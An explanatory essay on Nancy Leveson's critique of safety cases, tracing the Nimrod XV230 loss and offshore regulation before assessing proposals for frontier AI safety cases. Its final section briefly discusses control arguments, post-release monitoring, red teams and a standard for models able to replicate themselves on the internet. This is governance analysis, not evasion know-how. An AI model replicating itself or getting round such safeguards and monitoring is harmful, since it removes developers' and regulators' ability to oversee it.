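# Nancy Leveson's Critique of Safety Cases and Its Bearing on AI Safety Cases

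## What is a safety case, and how did the Nimrod's fail?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor examines it. In Britain, the operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft produce safety cases, and AI developers and researchers have more recently begun to use the method for AI models. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in 2011 that regulating by safety cases encourages developers and reviewers to confirm a conclusion they already hold. Part of her evidence was the loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, in 2006.

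### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the safety case must show to be true, for instance that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence consists of facts that bear on the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains how the evidence supports the claim.

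Authors often neglect the argument. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York whose work shaped British practice, complained that they pile up evidence without explaining how it connects to the safety requirements. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, repeats this complaint in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, along with Kelly's view that nobody can argue for safety without stating the context of use. A safety case therefore needs to specify which system it covers, what the system is doing, where, and within what limits.

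*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a small example, an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A design document specifies which pump the claim covers, and the user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a British legal standard that requires reducing a risk until further effort would be out of proportion to the gain. The makers' hazard log lists three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Each hazard gets its own claim, which is split into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For low blood sugar, that evidence might be bench tests in which the pump cut off an overdose.

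A safety case depends heavily on its hazard log. If the pump's battery can burn the patient and nobody has written that down, the argument about the other hazards could be sound at every step and the pump would still be dangerous. The log is filled through hazard analysis, the systematic search for states of a system that could lead to a loss, and for their causes. Hawkins adds that the people who write down the top claim are supposed to be finding out whether it holds, not assuming it.

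### How Britain came to rely on them

Safety cases are used in goal-based regulation, also called performance-based, where the regulator sets a required outcome and lets the developer choose how to reach it and show it. Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator instead requires particular design features or steps in development and safety work, and a company shows that it is safe by showing that it complied. For an oil platform, a prescriptive rule might fix the thickness of a fire wall, while a goal-based rule might require that the crew can survive a fire long enough to get off, by whatever mix of walls, sprinklers and lifeboats the operator prefers. The operator then uses a safety case to show that the platform meets that requirement.

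*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) sets out the usual complaints about prescriptive regulation, that it encourages bureaucratic habits in which companies comply without understanding their risks and that it can hold back industries whose technology changes quickly. The paper, which reviewed practice in six British industries, also found that switching to safety cases at times left companies confused about what they had to show, and that both regulators and companies needed training to handle safety cases properly. Judging a safety argument requires knowing the system nearly as well as the people who wrote the argument, which checking a prescribed wall thickness does not.

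Safety cases were first used in nuclear power. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required a licence to operate a nuclear installation, and the standard licence today requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, as ONR explains in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. In other industries, workplace safety law was a patchwork of specific rules, most of them written after accidents. A committee appointed in 1970 under Lord Robens recommended a broader approach, and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set general goals instead of detailed solutions. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries adopted them to show that they complied.

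The offshore oil industry lagged behind. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. According to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the Department of Energy had held back offshore safety by "many years" by keeping to narrow prescriptive rules. The department was also responsible for getting the oil out quickly. Cullen recommended that every installation have a safety case, which the regulator would have to accept before operations began. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reports that operators had finished putting them into practice by November 1995.

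In Cullen's report, the first purpose of a safety case was for the operator to demonstrate "to itself" that its activities were safe. The operator was also to keep revising the case in a continuing dialogue with the regulator.

The Ministry of Defence adopted safety cases from the mid-1990s and made them mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. For a new aircraft, engineers could write the safety case alongside the design and change the design if they could not show that it was safe. The Nimrod had been flying since 1969, so its safety case came decades after its design.

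### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF). On 2 September 2006 it was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people aboard while supporting coalition forces against the Taliban. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling in mid-air. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, declared an emergency and began descending towards Kandahar. They last made radio contact five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot above saw the Nimrod explode.

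Fuel had reached a hot-air duct in a compartment low in the fuselage, next to a fuel tank, where the crew could not get to the fire. An RAF Board of Inquiry thought the fuel had escaped during refuelling or leaked from a coupling or pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister the government then asked to examine the wider causes, had newer evidence and judged that the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling.

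If that is right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. The danger lay in the layout, which manufacturers had built up in stages: the original duct in about 1969, an extra cooling unit fed by the duct in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Maintenance crews looking for worn or damaged parts were unlikely to catch this kind of fault. Somebody had to ask what happens when fuel overflows just ahead of a compartment with a very hot pipe in it, and a safety case is meant to make people ask that sort of question.

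### What its authors missed

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's figures, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's own Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

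The Military Aviation Authority sets out several of the errors, which look worst beside the aircraft itself:

| Entry in the safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only during engine start | The duct was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
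| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The Nimrod safety case also failed to identify how fuel most likely reached the fire. During refuelling, fuel could escape from a valve just ahead of the compartment, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through the joints. Experience in service had already shown that this could happen.

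A mechanic who worked on the Nimrod could probably have corrected most of that table in an afternoon, but none was asked. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped draw up the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

The Nimrod safety case did list the hot duct as a fire hazard, Hazard H73. Its history is in the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation of further work. Some hazards, including H73, were both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression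 that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and when it later dealt with the outstanding hazards, it rated H73 "Tolerable".

Three organisations handled the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems left it open and did not disclose how much else was unfinished, and the other two signed off the work without checking it properly. BAE Systems later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. There had also been a physical warning in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, when a hot-air duct ruptured on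 another Nimrod, XV227.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave published the Review on 28 October 2009, after an inquiry of about 20 months involving hundreds of witnesses, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The Review is harshly critical of individuals and companies, but its central finding is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as a write-up of what they already believed, and an open hazard looked to them like unfinished paperwork. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs, and it affected the people checking the work as much as those doing it.

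Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, and had lulled people into a false sense of security. The Review lists a dozen shortcomings, including documents padded to justify an invoice, consultants who might never have seen the aircraft they were writing about, and audits that looked at process and ignored substance. Another, which closely anticipates Leveson's later argument, is that authors set out to argue that a platform was safe when they should have been examining why it might not be, and their safety cases became self-fulfilling prophecies. Haddon-Cave acknowledged that such complaints were not new. Cullen had heard similar ones in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

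The Review also blames factors beyond the safety case. The ministry was constantly reorganising from 1998 to 2006, with a target of cutting output costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave held that this harmed airworthiness. If a replacement aircraft had not been years late, XV230 would probably have been out of service by 2006.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but change nearly everything about how they were produced and used. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", to remind people that the job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He also wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them in-house, with front-line maintainers and operators playing a major role, and to keep them short enough to use. The Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up in 2010 following the Review, still calls them safety cases, but the idea of a document that starts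 from the risks has since resurfaced in work on AI.

Both critics and defenders of safety cases cite the Nimrod Review. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it so. It also describes the Review as naming safety cases a major contributor to the accident. Hawkins instead quotes the finding that XV230 would not have been lost if the Nimrod safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. He takes this as support for the view that safety cases are crucial, provided that people use them effectively. Haddon-Cave's own position in 2017 was closer to the defenders', as he considered safety cases "invaluable" and "here to stay", although in some fields they had become part of the problem.

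The finding that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft supports safety cases less than it first appears to, because a careful hazard analysis with no argument for safety attached would presumably also have found the fire risk and led people to deal with it. The critics' reading has a similar weakness, since an inspector enforcing prescriptive rules could just as easily leave reports unread or be misled by a contractor that hid its unfinished work. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" came from thirty years of flying and existed before anyone began writing the safety case, so the safety case cannot have created it. The assignment did not call for that belief either. Under the regulations of 2002, the purpose of a safety case was to find potentially catastrophic hazards and deal with them before they caused an accident. Its writers instead described an aircraft they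 already believed to be safe, and the main disagreement between critics and defenders is over how far a document that has to argue for safety makes that easier to do.

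## What does Leveson argue, and how have safety engineers replied?

Leveson began studying safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. She was a consultant to the presidential commission on the oil spill and helped write its report. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) recalled that many people were then suggesting safety cases would solve all the industry's problems. The commission recommended them, and Leveson said in testimony published by the MIT Energy Initiative that this was the only recommendation she had reservations about. Her paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, came out in November 2011. In the 2014 thread she repeated its arguments against adopting safety cases in the United States, citing confirmation bias, the expertise and staff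 regulators would need, and the lack of evidence that safety cases work.

In the paper, Leveson uses "safety case" narrowly to mean an argument for why a system is safe, because she found too many definitions in circulation. She criticizes a regime in which the company chooses both how to make its system safe and how to argue that it has done so. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, objected in the same thread that the English regulations for offshore installations and railways specify what a safety case must contain, so a company there cannot submit whatever argument it likes. Some of the people who replied to Leveson were defending this more constrained kind of document.

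### Confirmation bias

Leveson argued in her testimony that engineers told to show that a system is safe will collect evidence of safety. They seldom look for evidence against it, she said, and often ignore such evidence when they find it. In a set of slides from about the same time, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she added that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous.

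Suppose the makers of the insulin pump described earlier want to support the claim that it will not deliver an overdose. They test the cut-off two hundred times and it works every time. Someone asked to make the pump overdose a patient might instead try changing the battery halfway through a dose, and that one trial could be more informative than the two hundred tests. Reviewers have the same bias towards supporting evidence, according to Leveson, and they also start from a document that leaves out whatever its authors never looked for.

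Les Chambers, an engineer who had written the safety case for an environmental control system on an underground railway in Asia, agreed that confirmation bias was real but thought it affected every kind of regulation. Under any regime, he argued, a developer makes claims to a regulator and supplies the evidence, and "facts can be selective". A prescriptive regulator can confirm that a review took place and was well documented without learning whether the review was any good. Chambers asked how prescription would reduce the bias, and asked for a real example. Leveson answered that a required process is "not subject to confirmation bias", because a developer who has to follow it does not select what to tell the regulator, but she gave no example.

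Her preferred model is MIL-STD-882, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety. Its four groups of tasks cover managing the safety programme, identifying and analysing hazards, evaluating the design, and verifying compliance. The customer decides which tasks a project needs and approves the developer's safety plan. Developers must track each hazard throughout the system's life, eliminate or control it, and make sure later changes do not introduce new ones. The standard specifies the kinds of results a hazard analysis must produce, but not the method. Leveson likes this because standards that name a method can take decades to update and meanwhile hold engineers to obsolete techniques.

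Leveson classes this as prescriptive regulation because it prescribes the safety process, but not the design. Her example of the goal-based alternative is a rule that certain aircraft equipment must have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance per flight hour of giving undetected wrong information about the accuracy of its own data.

Leveson's answer to Chambers holds for omissions, because a developer required to submit a hazard analysis with specified contents cannot leave it out when the results are awkward. But the analysts still decide which hazards to list, how likely each one is and when to close it, and a team that believes its system is safe can get all of these judgments wrong. Listing the fire hazard in the Nimrod's hazard log, for example, did not ensure that it was assessed correctly.

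Leveson gave another example the next day. Experts on both sides of the Atlantic had produced a goal-based standard for air traffic control. Her project easily found that the analysis supporting it missed important cases and used probabilities "pulled from thin air". She presented this as a reason to distrust goal-based standards, but the faults were in the safety analysis. That analysis relied on fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures), which MIL-STD-882 would also have allowed.

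So Chambers was right that the bias survives under prescription. One advantage of Leveson's approach is that engineers start by asking how the system could cause harm, but a safety case regime can require that too. On Chambers's railway project, which employed 50 people for three years, the core safety document was a hazard log. The safety case came at the end and showed that the team had dealt with every hazard in the log. Leveson replied that such a document is just a final report, which everybody writes and which needs no special name. By then the two hardly disagreed about what engineers should do.

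In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) objected to Leveson's use of the term "confirmation bias". He defined it as believing a claim, acting on it, experiencing the world as if it were true, and believing it more for that reason alone. He thought Leveson was instead describing a reviewer who faces hundreds of pages, cannot follow half the mathematics, and accepts the conclusion more or less on faith. Psychologists use the term broadly enough to cover Leveson's account of authors, so the objection does not defeat her argument. The Nimrod fits even Ladkin's narrow definition, since thirty years of flying it as if it were safe had made people surer that it was. But Ladkin's description of the reviewer is useful because that problem needs a different remedy. A colleague assigned to look for contrary evidence can correct for authors who look only for support, but an overwhelmed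 reviewer needs a shorter document or more expertise.

Almost all the claims in this exchange rest on experience. One contributor to the discussion knew of companies that submit the same cases for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety case regulators, and saw no systematic bias. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, proposed experiments on whether priming reviewers to think a system is safe changes what they find, and whether an explicit argument helps or hinders them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported a narrower experiment on whether the notation engineers use for a safety argument influences its structure.

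### Expertise and staff

Leveson's second argument is that no regulator can be an expert in every type of argument and analysis that a company might submit. She recalled a European regulator who told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they relied on probabilistic risk assessment, in which the applicant calculates how likely an accident is. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable if they did not understand the designs, and he had no answer. Outsiders could not check the calculations either, because many of the design details are proprietary.

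Defenders reply that prescription only hides this problem. Rae pointed out that somebody still has to judge whether a rule suits the particular system, and that prescriptive regulation has no mechanism for recording that judgment. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that the committee that writes a standard is in effect building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. Its members argue about what evidence would be enough, then publish the list of evidence without the argument.

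On that account, a standard lets experts do the hard thinking once and reuse it, which works well when the next system resembles the last. When it doesn't, someone has to redo that thinking, but pure prescription assigns the job to nobody. Aviation, the industry Leveson favours, is also short of expertise. She testified that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot oversee the millions of parts in an airliner, so it delegates approvals to qualified engineers, some of whom work for the company they are checking.

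Leveson's third argument is about the number of regulatory staff. She reports that Norway's offshore regulator had about 100 people, each with a master's degree or equivalent training, doing compliance and audit work on 105 installations. In the United States, two agencies shared about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations.

| | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff or inspectors | about 100 | about 60 |
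| Installations | 105 | 3,500 |
| Installations per person | about 1 | about 58 |
| Working days per installation per year, at 220 days per person | about 210 | under 4 |

To match the Norwegian ratio, the United States would have needed more than 3,300 people, about 55 times as many as it had. The comparison is rough because it counts all installations equally, regardless of size, and compares Norwegian auditors with American inspectors, but the gap is so large that even substantial corrections would not close it. Four days is little time to read a safety case for an oil platform, let alone challenge it. It is also little time to check compliance with rules, although Leveson argues that prescriptive regulation needs fewer people.

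The most detailed reply came from Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime as a regulator at HSE in the 1990s and later led the design of Australia's offshore safety authority. In his review, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, which shares its title with Leveson's paper, he accepts that her points about confirmation bias are important. He says they are why both countries put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator, a role he thinks her paper neglects.

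Figures from the early years of the British regime support him. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by the end of March 1995, HSE assessors had sent companies 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before HSE would accept the safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of the notes, about 40% concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. Companies responded by installing new equipment and improving fire protection on escape routes, among other changes.

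This answers the charge that reviewers approve safety cases without scrutiny, at least for one well-funded regulator. It does not answer Leveson's point about staffing and, if anything, strengthens that point. If safety cases depend on regulators who can challenge them, a country with one inspector for every 58 installations should hesitate before adopting them. Leveson also reported that some of the American companies promoting safety cases wanted to avoid existing procedural standards and save money on hazard analysis. Wilkinson replied that complying with the British regime was neither cheap nor easy. HSE estimated the industry's costs through the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, but companies spent that money knowing that HSE would scrutinise their submissions.

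### Do safety cases work?

Leveson's last argument is that advocates have never shown safety cases to be better than the alternatives, and that the industries with the best safety records don't use them. Her examples include civil aviation and SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the nuclear submarine Thresher in 1963. Before then the Navy had lost a submarine every two or three years on average, and Leveson testified in 2011 that it had lost none in the 48 years since. (This leaves out the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 before the Navy had certified it under SUBSAFE.) Her paper also states that some industries with safety cases, "such as offshore oil exploration and production", have had much higher accident rates.

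Wilkinson found no source in the paper for the claim about offshore oil and said that published North Sea data do not support it. But the data he pointed to start only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they cannot show what difference it made. His objection to the submarine comparison is more convincing. Detailed rules suit the American nuclear fleet much better than the oil industry, because one organisation runs the fleet and it has only a few classes of boat. Offshore installations are run by many companies and range from drilling rigs to floating production ships, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design.

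Leveson herself gave the best reason to distrust these comparisons. When other members of the mailing list credited safety cases with Britain's good record on workplace safety, she answered that the record predated safety cases by at least a century, and that linking accident rates to a style of regulation is "dicey at best" because industries, politics and cultures differ so much. Her objection is sound and applies equally to civil aviation and SUBSAFE. Ladkin does not accept that civil aviation does without safety cases. He counts the documents that manufacturers submit to the FAA as safety cases, and thinks they are pretty good overall but pretty poor on aircraft software.

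Wilkinson complained that Leveson had made too little use of the one study available, a literature review that the consultancy Vectra prepared in 2003 on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British regime. Vectra found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Opinions differed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These findings are useful evidence of what people in the industry believed, but they don't measure accident rates.

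HSE's interim evaluation has the same limitation. Its researchers surveyed managers at 21 companies, who were generally positive. Of the 1,102 offshore workers who returned questionnaires, 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that risks were being managed or reduced. HSE also took risk estimates from 13 safety cases, which together implied four deaths a year before the planned safety improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%, most of it on three old platforms. HSE warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. Anyone who accepts Leveson's first argument also has reason to doubt the estimates, because they come from the safety cases themselves.

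In healthcare, THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* evaluated a programme at nine British hospitals, using 13 safety cases and 143 interviews. Clinical teams and senior leaders valued the safety cases for revealing risks. This is some evidence that writing a safety case can direct attention towards hazards.

Researchers at the University of York, where much of the method originated, have conceded much of the criticism. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak, accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism, and warn that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". But they reject as a false premise the idea that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. Early research at York insisted that a safety case should develop along with the design, though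 this describes how engineers are supposed to work, and practice on the Nimrod departed far from it.

Habli and colleagues also argue that hardly any safety activities have been proven effective, so researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and under what conditions. They sketch a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents required by the existing aviation standard. Researchers would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might add very little for a conventional wheel-braking system but reduce accidents and incidents for an unmanned aircraft that taxis itself. If so, safety cases would be most useful where engineers have the least experience to draw on. Such a study would be expensive,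 and they doubt whether industry would pay for it.

Rae had reached a similar position in 2014. He saw no reason why safety cases, done properly, should not be better than prescription, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently did them properly. He wrote that if a car is very safe below 40 miles an hour and everyone drives it at 50, at some point one has to stop calling it a safe car. That seems the fairest reply to defenders who blame each failure on a bad safety case. It applies to prescription too. If Wilkinson is right that the mature British and Australian regimes already follow most of Leveson's recommendations, that would count in favour of safety cases there.

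### Leveson's position in 2023

Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, still hold that arguing for a system's safety after building it cannot make it safe, and they want engineers to stop relying on approaches that try to do this. The article criticizes certification methods more broadly and does not mention safety cases by name. Most of these methods date from 40 to 60 years ago and assume that accidents happen when components fail. But software can cause an accident while doing exactly what its specification requires, if the specification is wrong. More rigorous programming does not prevent this, since a programmer can follow every coding standard and still correctly implement a dangerous requirement.

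Leveson and Thomas also criticize some prescriptive standards for requiring activities such as "identify errors" without explaining how to do them or what would be good enough. They think this leads to useless checklists. The complaint nearly applies to MIL-STD-882, which Leveson had praised for leaving methods open, although that standard does specify what kinds of results an analysis must produce.

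She has shifted her emphasis towards the quality of the hazard analysis. Analysts using the method she developed, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examine how the parts of a system control one another and identify which control actions could lead to a loss. She reports in her slides that when analysts applied it to a new American missile defence system, they found so many ways it could launch by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of those scenarios, every component was working as intended. A safety case could use an analysis like this as evidence, and without one, even an honestly written safety case might miss the same hazards. The 2023 article leaves open how regulators should certify systems that depend heavily on software, and how anyone could establish that a component built with AI meets its safety requirements.

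## How do proposals for AI safety cases answer the criticism?

Researchers who proposed safety cases for AI knew Leveson's paper, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) try to answer it in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, one of the most influential early proposals. They describe four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the AI system is not capable of causing a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would behave well even if it could cause one (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). Usually, a developer submits a safety case and an evaluator assesses it. They cite Leveson for a "core problem" with this procedure, which is that safety arguments often leave out important considerations and the evaluator may not notice. Their remedies include a rival document written by outsiders,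 monitoring after release, and turning arguments into fixed standards where possible.

### Risk cases, monitoring and hard standards

The rival document is a risk case, which sets out how the system could cause harm. Haddon-Cave proposed the name after the Nimrod inquiry, but as a replacement for the safety case. Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to read both cases, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". A team of outside experts would write the risk case, and the two sides would answer each other over several rounds, partly in person, much as the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees deliberate. Regulators would fund the outside teams so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case.

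Having an outside team write a risk case is a better answer to confirmation bias than having an independent reviewer. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off the work without reading the reports, but a team can't write a risk case without reading the evidence. The evaluator also no longer has to spot every omission alone, although they now have two documents to read and still need expertise to judge between two teams of experts. The outside team would need access to the model and the developer's test records, both of which the developer controls.

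Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the ministry was considering risk cases as a replacement for the safety case, not as a second document by a different author. The AI proposal is promising because a different author writes the second document.

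Clymer and colleagues also want outside auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds after release, and regulators to revoke certification if it does not. Users may find new ways to make a model misbehave, and a model that continues to learn may become more dangerous. Evidence gathered after release is valuable because the people who wrote the safety case did not select it, but somebody still has to check the argument against it. The Nimrod's safety case gave a leak rate for fuel couplings that experience in service had long contradicted.

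Monitoring may also detect problems too late. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, point out that a new kind of cyberattack could do its damage before anyone noticed and responded, and that a developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They add that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

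The third remedy is the weakest as a reply to Leveson. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards", such as the aviation rule that a navigation system must estimate the aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles at a specified reliability. That is a goal-based rule, much like Leveson's own example about aircraft equipment, whereas she wanted regulators to prescribe the safety work. A measurable goal leaves less room for argument because a regulator can fly the aircraft and check, but nobody can run a comparable test to check that a model will not help cause a catastrophe.

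Their other example is closer to prescription. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had adopted a standard that requires specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model can survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues justify it by arguing that the system is probably safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions well enough. But a model that cannot copy itself might still help someone make a weapon. The argument leaves out this risk, and a standard derived from an argument has the same gaps as the argument.

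Feakins and colleagues object to this remedy for a different reason. They argue that safety cases exist to give developers flexibility, so turning them into hard standards, which are rigid, defeats their purpose. The objection is fair if the standards replace the safety case, but much weaker if they only set a minimum.

### What a developer would have to prove

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the developer. It presumes that a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise, whereas everyone on the Nimrod presumed the aircraft was safe. But a presumption of unsafety can only guide the reviewer, because authors who already believe in their product will write the same document under either presumption. So it helps only if the reviewer is willing and able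 to reject the safety case. Buhl and colleagues accordingly want different parts of a company to write, review and stress-test the case, and outsiders to take part. They warn that if nobody solves such problems, safety cases could end up "unreliable, biased, and overly relied upon".

The reviewer also needs a target to judge the argument against. As an illustration, the paper defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No feasible amount of testing could show that a system meets this target. If such events happen at random, it would take about 30 million years of operation without one to be 95% confident that the true rate was below the threshold. A thousand copies of the system, running independently, would each need 30,000 years. An estimate of the system's risk would therefore have to come from a calculation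 based on assumptions about who might misuse the model and how. Leveson's European regulator had no way to check this kind of calculation.

Clymer and colleagues offer a different illustrative threshold, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the deployment period, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. For a one-year deployment, this threshold is 10,000 times more lenient. Neither paper presents its number as a considered proposal, and their definitions of disaster differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that there is little basis for choosing such numbers.

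Goemans and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI*, chose not to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that attaching test results to one would suggest a rigour that does not exist. Their top-level claim is instead that the system poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. This is more honest but, as they acknowledge, leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A developer that wants to release its model will be tempted to interpret the word in its own favour.

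Buhl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that conditions in the industry favour safety cases over specific rules. Most of their reasons also bear on Leveson's objections, and they do not all point the same way:

| Condition in frontier AI | Why Buhl and colleagues think it favours safety cases | What it means for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do not know which precise actions reduce risk enough | Rules could lock in inadequate or unnecessary practices | There is no settled standard for judging an argument |
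| Developers know much more than regulators | Developers are better placed to identify adequate practices | The reviewer depends on the developer for the facts |
| Only a handful of companies build such systems | Few companies bear the cost, and review can be prompt and thorough | The shortage of staff is easier to fix |
| Those companies are well resourced | They can afford to comply | They can also outspend the regulator |

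The small number of frontier developers is an answer to one of Leveson's arguments. She worried about inspectors spread across thousands of offshore installations, whereas a government could plausibly assign a whole team to each developer. Those teams would have to work quickly, because a model can change substantially within months.

The gap in knowledge less clearly favours safety cases. Buhl and colleagues treat it as a reason to let developers choose their own methods, but Leveson argues that it leaves regulators unable to tell whether those methods are any good. Both are right, so the gap favours safety cases only where a regulator can hire or borrow people who understand the systems. Buhl and colleagues concede that inadequate safety cases will sometimes pass because review is subjective, and that regulators who do not have to specify adequate practices may develop less expertise. They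 suggest using rules where a risk is well understood, and gradually replacing safety cases with rules as each level of capability becomes familiar.

### The AI Security Institute's sketches

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has done much of the work of turning these proposals into actual arguments. In a 2024 statement, AISI said that a safety case can be tailored to each developer's approach to safety. It also asked for "negative evidence", meaning searches for signs that a system is unsafe, including countercases and red teams (people who try to break the safety measures). A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the searchers were capable and had good reason to succeed, so AISI wants the safety case to show this too. This is a more direct answer than any of the notation to Leveson's point about authors who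 never look for contrary evidence.

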